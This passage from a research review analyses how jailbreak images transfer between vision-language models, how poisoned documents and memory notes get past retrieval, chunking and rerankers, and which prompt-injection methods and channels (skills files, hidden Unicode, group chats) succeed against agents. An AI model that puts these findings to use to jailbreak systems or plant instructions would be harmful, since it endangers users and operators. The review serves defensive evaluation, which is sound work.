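Some models have no separate adapter. Developers convert text and images into tokens and train these models on both from the start. If adapters alone prevented transfer, jailbreak images should transfer better between these models. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, using Chameleon, a jointly trained model from Meta. They built images and text suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter version and tested them on 80 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded for the best attack of each type.

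| Attack | Chameleon-7B (source) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image | 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text suffix | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The images had no effect on the larger Chameleon, and on LLaVA-1.6, which does have an adapter, they added one success out of 80 requests. Text suffixes worked better on LLaVA-1.6, but only with some settings. A suffix built using 10 example requests succeeded 41.3% of the time, while one built using 20 succeeded 7.5% of the time, slightly below the rate with no attack.

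Rando and colleagues measured the 72.5% on a modified version of Chameleon. The normal model rounds each part of an image to the nearest token, which blocks the usual way of calculating how to adjust the pixels, so they replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation. In a related test with a separate image for each request, they restored the normal rounding. The success rate of one kind of image then fell from 70.0% to 0.0% on the model it was built for, so its failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. The other kind fell only to 47.5%, but it still failed completely on the larger Chameleon.

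Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Chameleon models also represent images differently, but they did not measure this. The only vision-language models they tested have adapters, although they note that most leading models are jointly trained. The explanation is therefore well supported for models with adapters but much less so for the products most people use.

Treating an image as a change to the representation is also problematic, because every model receives the same pixels, and changes to pixels did transfer between the classifiers. The comparison makes sense only from the language model's side, where an image arrives as numbers that a particular adapter produced. Put another way, training makes models agree about ordinary pictures but gives them little reason to agree about strange patterns. If so, images with readable words or recognisable shapes should transfer better.

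### Images that transfer better

Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested a different reason for the failures. A 20-token text suffix has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while a 512-by-512-pixel image has about 10 to the power of 2 million. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits a peculiarity of one model, or of eight, rather than a weakness that other models share. They thought limiting the search might help.

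In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made image jailbreaks less likely to fail on other models. They discouraged images that depended on exact pixel values and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The resulting images contained patterns that looked like text. The table compares their attack's average success rate on other models with that of UMK, an older attack that optimises an image and a text suffix together. Both attacks used Qwen2-VL-7B as the source model.

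| Target models and requests | No attack | UMK | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, SafeBench | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| Five open models, AdvBench | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| Three closed models, mixed requests | 20.0% | 14.6% | 32.3% |

UMK succeeded on 97.8% of the SafeBench requests on its source model but made the other models less likely to give harmful answers than they were with no attack. Cui and colleagues' single image, by contrast, clearly transferred. Limiting the search lowered its SafeBench success rate on the source model from 89.8% to 81.6% but raised the average on four other models from 52.0% to 71.8%. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion, and the text-like patterns also fit the idea that models respond most similarly to things they have learned to recognise.

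The attack's improvement is smaller than the headline rates suggest. Without the attack, the open models already answered two-fifths of the SafeBench requests. Cui and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests. On AdvBench, the new wording alone succeeded about 25% of the time on four of the other models, mostly because of LLaVA, while the wording and image together succeeded 57.6% of the time. The three closed models were small or old, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3 Haiku, and the attack raised their average by only 12 points.

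Image jailbreaks built on one model can also work on newer models. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to build images that succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reported no success rates for plain requests to these two models, but a simpler attack, putting the request in an image as text, succeeded less than 20% of the time on each. On two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B, their images succeeded 70.0% and 78.6% of the time, compared with about 5% for plain requests.

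However, Zhang and colleagues combined transfer with an adaptive attack. They trained small classifiers on each target's past responses to predict whether it would refuse and whether its answer would be harmful, then used the predictions to guide the images. Removing either classifier cut success on the two open targets by 15 to 31 points.

Those classifiers don't account for all of the transfer. Zhang and colleagues also tested FORCE, another 2026 method, which reduces an image's reliance on features specific to its source model. It succeeded 66.1% and 74.6% of the time on the same two open targets. The 2024 finding still describes simple optimised images well, but it no longer supports a general claim that jailbreak images don't transfer.

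### Attacks that combine images and text

An attacker can also combine an image with a text suffix. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Align is not Enough* that images and suffixes built separately transferred weakly, that pairing them helped only somewhat, and that building them together worked better. When they moved attacks from LLaVA-7B to LLaVA-13B, a suffix succeeded 10% of the time, an image 24%, and a jointly built pair 46%. The tests include no rates for requests without an attack, so each figure may include requests that the model would have answered anyway.

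Attacks succeeded less often on larger models. On GPT-4o, the joint attack got past refusals at most 7% of the time, and at most 4% of the model's answers fulfilled the request. UMK's poor results also show that building an image and text together is not enough to make an attack transfer.

Other combined attacks transfer better to other models. Prompts that *VERA-V* (2025) developed against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4o, 62% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 66% on InternVL3-8B. The rate was lowest on GPT-4o, even though it has the same developer as GPT-4o-mini.

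Some attacks hide the request in a picture's meaning and do not need finely tuned pixels. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four such attacks on six leading models. One attack, which wrote the request in a cipher of visual symbols, succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. A model that resists every optimised image could still be vulnerable to these attacks, which depend on the model's ability to understand pictures.

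Adding vision can also make a model more vulnerable to harmful text requests. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it was built from. Harmful text requests with no image succeeded 45.0% of the time on LLaVA and 36.5% on Vicuna. LLaVA's developers had retrained the language model while adding vision, whereas Llama 3.2-Vision's developers left the original language model unchanged, and the parts they added have no effect when there is no image. Testing only the image channel after adding vision could therefore miss new weaknesses in the text channel.

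### What a failed transfer test tells a model's owner

The owner of an open model learns very little from a failed transfer test, because anyone can download the model and build an image for it directly. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded on every model they attacked this way. The test does show whether an image made for another model works unchanged, which matters if the main concern is unskilled people copying attacks from the internet. To learn how well the model resists a skilled attacker, the owner has to attack it directly.

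This result is more useful to the owner of a closed model. An outsider can't calculate how each pixel affects that model's answer, so one of the easier attacks is to build an image on an open model and hope that it transfers. If such images fail, that is evidence that the closed model resists this attack, provided the testers used recent methods and several source models and compared the results with plain requests. A test that used only methods from 2024 would be weak evidence about the attacks of 2026.

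A company might train an open model further on its own data and keep the result private. The results from the 13 Llama versions and the partial transfer between closely related vision-language models suggest that attacks developed on the open model could work on the private one. The company should include the open model among its source models, and it should not be reassured if attacks developed on unrelated models fail.

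A failed transfer test also doesn't cover attackers who learn from the target's answers. *PolyJailbreak* revises combinations of text and images through repeated queries, without access to a model's internals, and succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. The owner of a closed model does have access to its internals, and can prepare for stronger attackers by optimising images against it directly. Success in that test would show how much the model's safety depends on keeping its weights secret, though not that outsiders could do the same.

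## Poisoned documents that work in one retrieval system and fail in another

In tests of typed, spoken and image attacks, the payload always reaches the model, but a document planted among thousands of others reaches it only if the search software retrieves it. A planted document's success therefore depends on the search software and the other documents as well as the model, so the same attack can work almost every time in one system and rarely in another.

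### How a document reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant text and gives it to a model along with the user's question. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant how much parental leave the company offers. A typical system works in five steps:

1. In advance, the software cuts every document into chunks, often a few hundred characters long.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists.
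3. The software converts the question in the same way and finds the chunks closest to it, perhaps the top 50.
4. A second model, called a reranker, reads each of these chunks alongside the question and scores how well it answers. The software keeps the best few.
5. The language model receives the question and the surviving chunks, and writes an answer.

Many experiments leave out the chunking and reranking.

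An attacker who can add documents to the collection that a system searches, called the corpus, might plant an instruction, which is a prompt injection, or a false statement, such as the wrong number of days' leave. Researchers call both "corpus poisoning". In the tests of custom GPTs, the user told the GPT which file to read, but a retrieval system only passes a poisoned document to the model if it ranks high enough against the other documents.

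### Multiplying the steps

The attack succeeds only if the search finds the planted chunk, the reranker keeps it and the model then does what the attacker wants:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{found})\cdot P(\text{kept}\mid\text{found})\cdot P(\text{effect}\mid\text{found and kept}).$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the attack works 27% of the time. If the company then installs a reranker that keeps the planted chunk only 5% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 2.7%. The model is as likely as before to act on planted text that reaches it, but a tester who saw only the final figures might credit it with a tenfold improvement.

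The probabilities have to be conditional, because a feature that helps a document at one step can hurt it at the next. A page stuffed with words from the question may rank high in the search but low with a reranker that looks for a clear answer. Multiplying a search rate from one study by a reranking rate from another can therefore give the wrong result.

### Three attacks in a longer pipeline

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three published attacks in a system with search only, then in one that also used chunking and reranking. They used three standard question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO) and six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of targeted questions for which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows averages over all datasets and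 models.

| Attack | ASR, search only | ASR, with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.4% | 15.0% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.7% | 16.5% |
| Joint-GCG | 91.7% | 32.1% |

No individual result was below 83% in the first system or above 37% in the second. The language models were the same in both.

Nie and colleagues' explanation is that the attackers had optimised whole documents, and chunking broke them up. They measured how much of a document's similarity to the question survived in its best chunk:

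$$\text{signal retention}=\frac{\max_{c}\ \text{similarity}(\text{question},\,c)}{\text{similarity}(\text{question},\,\text{whole document})},$$

where *c* runs over the document's chunks. With 128-character chunks, the median was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three attacks, far below the 0.70 or so at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk. But Joint-GCG retained the least and still succeeded about twice as often as the others, so this measure can't be the whole explanation.

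The longer pipeline is not a reliable defence either. Nie and colleagues designed an attack for it that had a success rate between 88.8% and 95.9%. Chunking and reranking had stopped attacks built for a simpler system, but an attacker who expected those steps could get past them.

### Competition from genuine documents

An attack's success depends on the other documents in the corpus as much as on the software. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five standard datasets, then tested again after adding more texts containing the correct answers. The table shows two of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The retrieval score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how successfully the planted texts got into the search results.

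| Corpus | PoisonedRAG: retrieval | PoisonedRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG-AK: retrieval | CorruptRAG-AK: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 62% | 0.95 | 88% |
| More correct texts | 0.48 | 11% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 0.19 | 3% | 0.17 | 20% |

For most questions in the original dataset, only one of the top five search results contained the right answer, which left room for planted texts. Adding correct texts pushed some of the planted ones out of the results and gave the model better evidence against the rest. When Zhang and colleagues let the system retrieve more texts from the enlarged corpora, it retrieved more planted texts too, but most attacks did not become more effective.

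The two attacks also show that retrieval rate is not a reliable measure of success rate. In the middle row, CorruptRAG-AK had the lower retrieval score but changed the answer more than four times as often.

Even on the original dataset, PoisonedRAG's 62% is well below the 86% to 93% that Nie and colleagues found with search alone. The two groups used different language models and embedding models, so a published rate may not carry over to other models, even with the same attack and dataset.

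A larger corpus is not necessarily safer. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious text per question in 11 standard corpora, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The text never appeared in the top five results unless they had optimised it for retrieval. Optimised text usually did appear there, and its success rate had no visible relationship to corpus size.

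How closely the genuine documents matched the question mattered more. Chang and colleagues measured this by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document, which a planted text has to beat to enter the top five. On a medical corpus where this score averaged about 0.64, the optimised text always got in. On MS-MARCO, the score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. Five good documents on the right subject might therefore keep out a planted text that a million documents on other subjects would not.

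The attack also depended on the embedding model. Text optimised for one small open model appeared in the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used an OpenAI model. Text optimised for one model often worked well on others from the same family. An attacker may therefore need to know or guess which embedding model a company uses.

### Retrieved every time but never hidden

Some attackers also want their documents to stay out of sight until someone asks the right question. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested attacks that each plant two documents meant to work together, and scored them on two measures:

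- **Co-retrieval:** both documents appear in the top results for the question the attacker is targeting.
- **Stealth:** the documents appear in the results for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

An attack counted as an "overall success" only if it met both conditions. Thornton tried 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from a computer security forum and 25 on articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia. The figures below are for search by embeddings alone, counting the top five results.

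| Corpus | Co-retrieval | Stealth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum | 19 of 50 (38%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| FEVER | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |

On the forum, attacks that met one goal were less likely to meet the other. If co-retrieval (38%) and stealth (62%) had been independent, about 24% of attacks would have achieved both. Only 3 of the 19 co-retrieved attacks were stealthy, or 6% of all attacks. Another of Thornton's tables gives the stealth rate as 48%, which would still predict 18%.

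Thornton suggests that documents about bypassing security stand out in a general encyclopedia, so the system retrieves them for any question that touches on security. They are easier to hide on a forum full of similar language, where more documents compete with them for retrieval. The sample also included only 2,000 of 96,561 FEVER articles, so there was little genuine security material to retrieve instead. However, none of the nine attacks in an earlier FEVER pilot was stealthy either.

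Thornton reports the FEVER result as 0% attack success, which could easily mislead because anyone who asked the targeted question would have retrieved both planted documents every time. The attack's lack of stealth protects users only if somebody notices the documents appearing where they don't belong and removes them. FEVER was more exposed than the forum when measured by co-retrieval, but less exposed when measured by overall success.

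### Changing the search method

Thornton then switched the forum to hybrid search, which combines embeddings with a keyword score. Co-retrieval fell from 38% to 0% for the same 50 attacks. After Thornton adapted the attacks to both kinds of search, co-retrieval rose to 100%, and 20% to 44% of attacks met both conditions, depending on the keyword weight.

Thornton calls this a harder target than the original system, comparing the 20% to 44% with the earlier 38%. But the 38% is a co-retrieval rate, and the comparable overall success rate is 6%. On either measure, the adapted attacks did better against hybrid search than the original attacks did without it. This may be partly because Thornton tested the adapted attacks on only 2,000 forum documents.

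Hybrid search also failed to keep out a cruder attack. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents that repeated the user's question. With five such documents per question, at least one reached the top ten for every question about scientific claims and for 91% of questions in a medical corpus. Thornton's attempt to add keywords to the original attacks had failed, so "hybrid search" can't be treated as a single defence with a known effect. The two studies used the same kind of keyword score but differed in their corpora, their embedding methods and how they combined keyword and embedding results.

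Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only part of the question. When the attackers' documents contained two random terms from the question, the search retrieved them for 39.5% of long scientific questions and 84.8% of medical ones. The medical questions averaged only about 2.5 usable terms, so two terms often covered the whole question. The difference therefore reflects how people phrased their questions more than which corpus was safer.

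### Three attacks on an agent's memory

Some agents save notes from earlier conversations and search them later, much as a RAG system searches documents. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can affect future conversations. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) compared three such attacks on two memories, one of synthetic notes and one that included facts from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of targeted questions for which a planted note appeared in the top five. The last column gives the results when the synthetic test was repeated with Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to rewrite notes before storing them.

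| Attack | Synthetic notes | Notes with Wikipedia facts | Synthetic notes, rewritten by Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 14% | 58% | 0% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 0% | 5% |

AgentPoison worked equally well on both memories, MINJA worked much better on the second, and the search never retrieved InjecMEM from the second memory. Rewriting the notes stopped AgentPoison completely, because that attack depends on exact wording, but had little effect on InjecMEM, which had been the weakest. AgentPoison's perfect score also assumes that the attacker can get a trigger phrase into the user's question. Without the phrase, its rate was 25%.

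Each memory held only 1,000 notes. In the second, only 82 were real Wikipedia passages, and the other 918 were synthetic notes on other subjects. Gowda used 50 questions and repeated the test three times. Gowda attributes MINJA's better performance in the second memory to its more uniform topics, but that is hard to reconcile with so many notes on other subjects. A more likely explanation, consistent with Chang and colleagues' results, is that few notes competed to answer factual questions. The targeted questions changed along with the notes, so the test can't isolate the effect of either.

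These rates differ greatly from MINJA's original results, which *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives as 98.2% for "injection success" and 76.8% for average ASR. Injection success measures whether the agent stores the malicious note, a step that comes before retrieving it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also notes that the original tests largely used idealised settings.

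An attack can fail at the storage step. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack that needed the agent to save the same payload hundreds of times. A memory system that deleted duplicates would defeat it, whatever model the agent used.

### Why retrieval and effect need separate figures

Gowda defines total success as the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acts on a retrieved note. In a test of GPT-4o-mini with tools such as email and a calendar, the search retrieved AgentPoison's notes for 47 of 50 questions (94%), and the agent acted on them in 51% of those cases, so total success was 48%. The agent acted on none of the MINJA notes, but the search retrieved them for only five questions, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini would resist them.

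A poisoned document can also be retrieved and have no measurable effect. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) planted web pages containing instructions and gave 104 of them to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Every page reached the models because the researchers had chosen only pages that the search ranked in the top five. They found no confirmed case of either model following a planted instruction, although four cases per test remained unclear.

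The filter removed 83 of the 104 pages, but this 80% reduction in retrieval doesn't show a reduction in risk because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, there were no confirmed attacks to reduce. The lack of confirmed attacks isn't strong evidence of safety either. Five answers that first looked like successes lacked the cipher the attacker had asked for, so the models may have been too weak to comply. The researchers also finalized their scoring rules after seeing preliminary results.

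Other models were easier to influence once planted text had reached them. Chang and colleagues found that one retrieved text could force a fixed answer from most of the 11 models they tested, with success rates often close to 100%. Thornton put poisoned documents directly into the context of five models, and the attack's success rate ranged from 46.7% against GPT-5.3 to 93.3% against Llama 4. Even the effect on the answer depends on what researchers count. In Thornton's test, the attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 60.0%, but a judge model found a safety violation in only 6.7% of Claude's answers.

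A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the protection comes from the search or from the model. Suppose two systems each have a rate of 5%. In the first, the search retrieves the planted document 5% of the time and the model always follows it. In the second, the search always retrieves the document and the model follows it 5% of the time. An attacker who learned to get documents retrieved every time could raise the first system's rate to 100%, but the second's would stay at 5%.

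### From a benchmark to a company's own documents

A 90% attack success rate on a standard question-answering dataset may greatly overstate the risk to a company. The company's files might contain many good passages on the same subject, its software might split or filter out the planted text, and the attacker might not know which embedding model the company uses. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks were less effective in longer conversations, because the system rewrote each question before searching.

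The same rate could also understate the risk. A company may have only one document about an internal procedure, or none, so a planted page would have little to compete with in retrieval. If the company's files are full of technical language, malicious text may be harder to spot. An attack that fails on the benchmark may also do better elsewhere, as MINJA did when Gowda changed the notes and the questions.

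In Thornton's smallest test, three attacks optimised for other corpora all failed to appear in searches of 156,777 documents from a network security company. When Thornton optimised attacks using that system's own embedding model, all three ranked first or second. Three attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but either result alone would have badly misled the company.

A company can test whether poisoned documents would work in its own retrieval system by planting harmless test documents in a copy of it. The test should use questions that staff actually ask, and record whether the search finds each document, whether the reranker keeps it, and whether the model acts on it. The company needs to repeat the test after changing the chunk size, embedding model or reranker, even if the language model stays the same.

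## Tests that cross many attack methods with many channels

Most of the comparisons so far moved one payload, or a few, between channels. An attacker chooses both the method and the channel, so a tester also needs to know whether the best method depends on the channel. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. If there is an interaction, a tester with 13 methods and 16 channels has to try all 208 combinations. Otherwise 28 are enough, because the tester can rank the methods on one channel and the channels with one method.

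### Thirteen methods in DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source framework for building agents. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an August 2026 version of it for the Chinese technology company Tencent. They planted instructions in 16 kinds of content, such as web pages, calendar entries and code comments, using 13 attack methods to pursue 35 goals. They presented each kind of content in two modes: in text mode, the agent received a plain-text version, and in file mode, the researchers built a real web page, spreadsheet or other file and extracted what the model would see. They ran each combination once with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 14,560 runs.

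The researchers call the 16 kinds of content "channels", but the agent read all of them through six tools. By this report's definitions, most of the 16 are tool output or retrieved documents.

One of the 13 methods was a baseline that stated the attacker's goal with no trick. Each figure in the table is the share of 560 runs in which a rule-based check found that the agent had fully met the attacker's goal.

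| Method | ASR, text mode | ASR, file mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending the user's task is finished | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Disguised wording | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Escape characters | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| **Plain instruction (baseline)** | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Confusing format | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Added prefix | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Cross-channel instruction | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Labelling the instruction important | 2.9% | 3.8% |
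| Flooding with extra text | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Splitting the payload | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Combined method | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Stealth instruction | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Nine of the 12 elaborate methods did worse than the plain instruction in text mode, and eight did worse in file mode. Some of the gaps are too small to matter. In text mode, for example, the confusing format succeeded 28 times and the plain instruction 31 times. But telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions worked only once in 560 text-mode runs.

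Ying and colleagues don't explain this. A plausible reason is that the agent recognizes well-known attack phrases, since it explicitly refused in 68.4% of all runs. The method that labels the instruction important resembles the stock AgentDojo payload used in *ASPI*, and in text mode it did about half as well as the plain instruction. A test that uses only familiar attack wording could make an agent look safer than it is.

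### Sixteen kinds of content

The next table uses the same measure, and each figure comes from 455 runs. "Skills" are reusable instructions that an agent loads to learn how to do a task, and hidden Unicode is text written in characters that people can't see.

| Content | ASR, text mode | ASR, file mode |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Translation | 7.9% | 8.8% |
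| Calendar event | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Configuration file | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Structured data | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Code comment | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Log file | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Transaction record | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Markdown | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% |

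Skills were risky in both modes, perhaps because, like tool descriptions, they are supposed to contain instructions. Hidden Unicode never worked in text mode but had the highest success rate in file mode. Ying and colleagues conclude that replacing a real file with plain text can remove the feature that gets the payload to the model.

File mode had a higher average than text mode (6.2% against 5.1%), but hidden Unicode accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the averages are 4.9% in file mode and 5.4% in text mode.

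The choice of goals also affects these rankings. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a target string, while the other 32 required an action such as sending an email. A second judge, a language model, scored 35.7% of runs with the first kind of goal as full successes, and 2.5% with the second. At those rates, the three easy goals produced more than half of all successes, so a method or a kind of content could rank high mainly because it makes the agent repeat a string. Hidden Unicode succeeded 116 times in file mode, but only 39 of those runs had an easy goal, so easy goals can't explain its result.

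The results also depend on the judge. Disguised wording was the second-best method under the rule-based check, with a success rate of 13.6% in both modes. Under the language-model judge, its rate was about 9%, slightly below that of escape characters.

### What the totals show about interaction

Ying and colleagues published rates for each method and each kind of content, but not for each combination of the two, so their tables can't show whether the best method for a web page is also the best for a calendar entry. The methods ranked in almost the same order in both modes, with the same three on top and a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

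File mode raised the rates of 11 methods but not those of the two strongest, which is the one hint of an interaction between method and channel. Hidden Unicode may also have helped the weaker methods more, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

A full table would also be noisy. Each combination of method, content type and mode had only 35 runs, one for each goal. If the true success rate were 5%, about one in six of these cells would show no successes.

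### Channels that admit different methods

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer, using working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Seven channels, 12 attack methods and five goals make 420 possible cases, but some methods don't exist in some channels, and only 169 cases were usable. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

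| Channel | Methods | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (three apps) | 1 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 1 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 10 | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 10 | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Online tutorial | 10 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
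| All cases | 12 | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group chats and code repositories look by far the most dangerous, but each was tested with a method used on no other channel. In group chats, the attacker made a direct request to the agent. In repositories, the attacker hid harmful code that ran when the agent installed or imported the package, so the model didn't have to follow a planted instruction. The results can't show how much of the risk came from the channel and how much from the method.

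Zhao and colleagues found one cause in the software. OpenClaw passes messages from anyone in a group chat to the model in the user role, while it labels tool output as a tool result. Kaya and colleagues showed, using a planted product review, that this label alone can make a large difference. But a direct request sent by email might also have worked better than the ten elaborate methods, as the plain instruction often did in DeepSeek Harness.

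The uneven grid also distorts the totals. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of 169 cases, and 15 of those failures were in group chats. Its overall failure rate is only 10.7% because the three channels with ten methods supply 150 of the cases. If each of the seven channels counted equally, the rate would be 50.3%. Neither figure is a natural average, because the number of cases in a channel depends on how many methods the researchers could fit to it, not how often attackers use it.

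Email, local documents and online tutorials can be compared more fairly because they share the same ten attack methods and five goals. The most vulnerable model was GPT-5.3-Codex for email, GLM-5 for local documents and Gemini 3.1 Pro for tutorials, which again suggests that a channel's effect depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for each method, so the comparison can't show whether the most effective method also changed from channel to channel.

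Even these three channels differed in more than where the payload was placed. The user asked the agent to complete every item in the local document but only to check and reply to recent emails, so the agent had more reason to act on an extra item in the document. Some of the ten methods also imitate an email and would look out of place in a programming tutorial.

### Runs that stop too soon

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. It crossed 40 tasks with 56 attacks, for 2,240 possible combinations. Not every task had a suitable place for every attack, and the number of runs per model ranged from 94 to 1,977.

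The average ASR per run was 19.6% with every model weighted equally and 19.2% with models weighted by their number of runs, so the uneven coverage hardly affects the average. It could affect comparisons between models much more. Each of the first 20 tasks has results from 18 or 19 models, but each of the other 20 has results from only 12 to 16. The average ASR was 23.6% on the first group of tasks and 11.7% on the second. A model missing many of the later tasks could look more vulnerable just because attacks succeeded more often on the earlier ones.

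Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness because many of the model's runs stopped early when they hit the spending limit, which was between $1 and $3 per task. A rule-based check on the same runs gave 11.4%, although it can count an ordinary action as a successful attack.

Stopping early can also distort a comparison between channels, because a payload, such as a poisoned document, can succeed only if the model reads it. Suppose a model would follow 20% of the payloads it reads, whether they are in a project's introductory file or its build log. If 95% of runs reach the introductory file, which the agent reads at the start, but only 40% reach the log, the measured success rates would be 19% and 8%. The log would look safer only because the agent reads it later. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how many runs hit the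 limit and the success rate among runs that reached the payload.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded the channel of each payload but did not report success rates by channel. They did test whether attacks depended on the software around the model, by replaying successful attacks with the same model and task in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. Part of that drop may be chance, since they replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once. Even so, rates measured in one agent framework may not hold in another.

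### A competition across three settings

Competitors can adapt their attacks to each target, whereas a benchmark uses methods that researchers have chosen. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it.

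Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call tools such as email, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% against coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies, then checked the results by hand. Overall, the strategies had similar success rates, with 24 of the 27 succeeding between 3.0% and 4.3% of the time. But the top three strategies differed by setting, and only one, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, made the top three in more than one setting.

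This is the most direct evidence that the best method depends on where the attack takes place, but it isn't conclusive because the settings also differed in their goals and tools. For example, a strategy that relies on running commands suits an agent that can run them. Competitors also chose which strategies to try, and a typical attempt combined about four, which makes it hard to attribute a success to any one of them.

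The riskiest setting also varied by model. Dziemian and colleagues say that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. But their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. Three other models couldn't process images, so competitors never attacked them in the computer-use setting, and the overall attack success rates for those models cover fewer kinds of risk.

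### Attacks found on strong and weak models

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the success rate depended heavily on which model the attacks had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

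Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while weak models also fall for simpler tricks. Selection could produce much the same pattern without any such weakness. Robust models are harder to break, so an attack that breaks one is more likely to be strong. The few scenarios in which competitors broke Claude Opus 4.5 may also have been easier to attack on any model. Competitors could have developed an attack on several models before using it on Opus.

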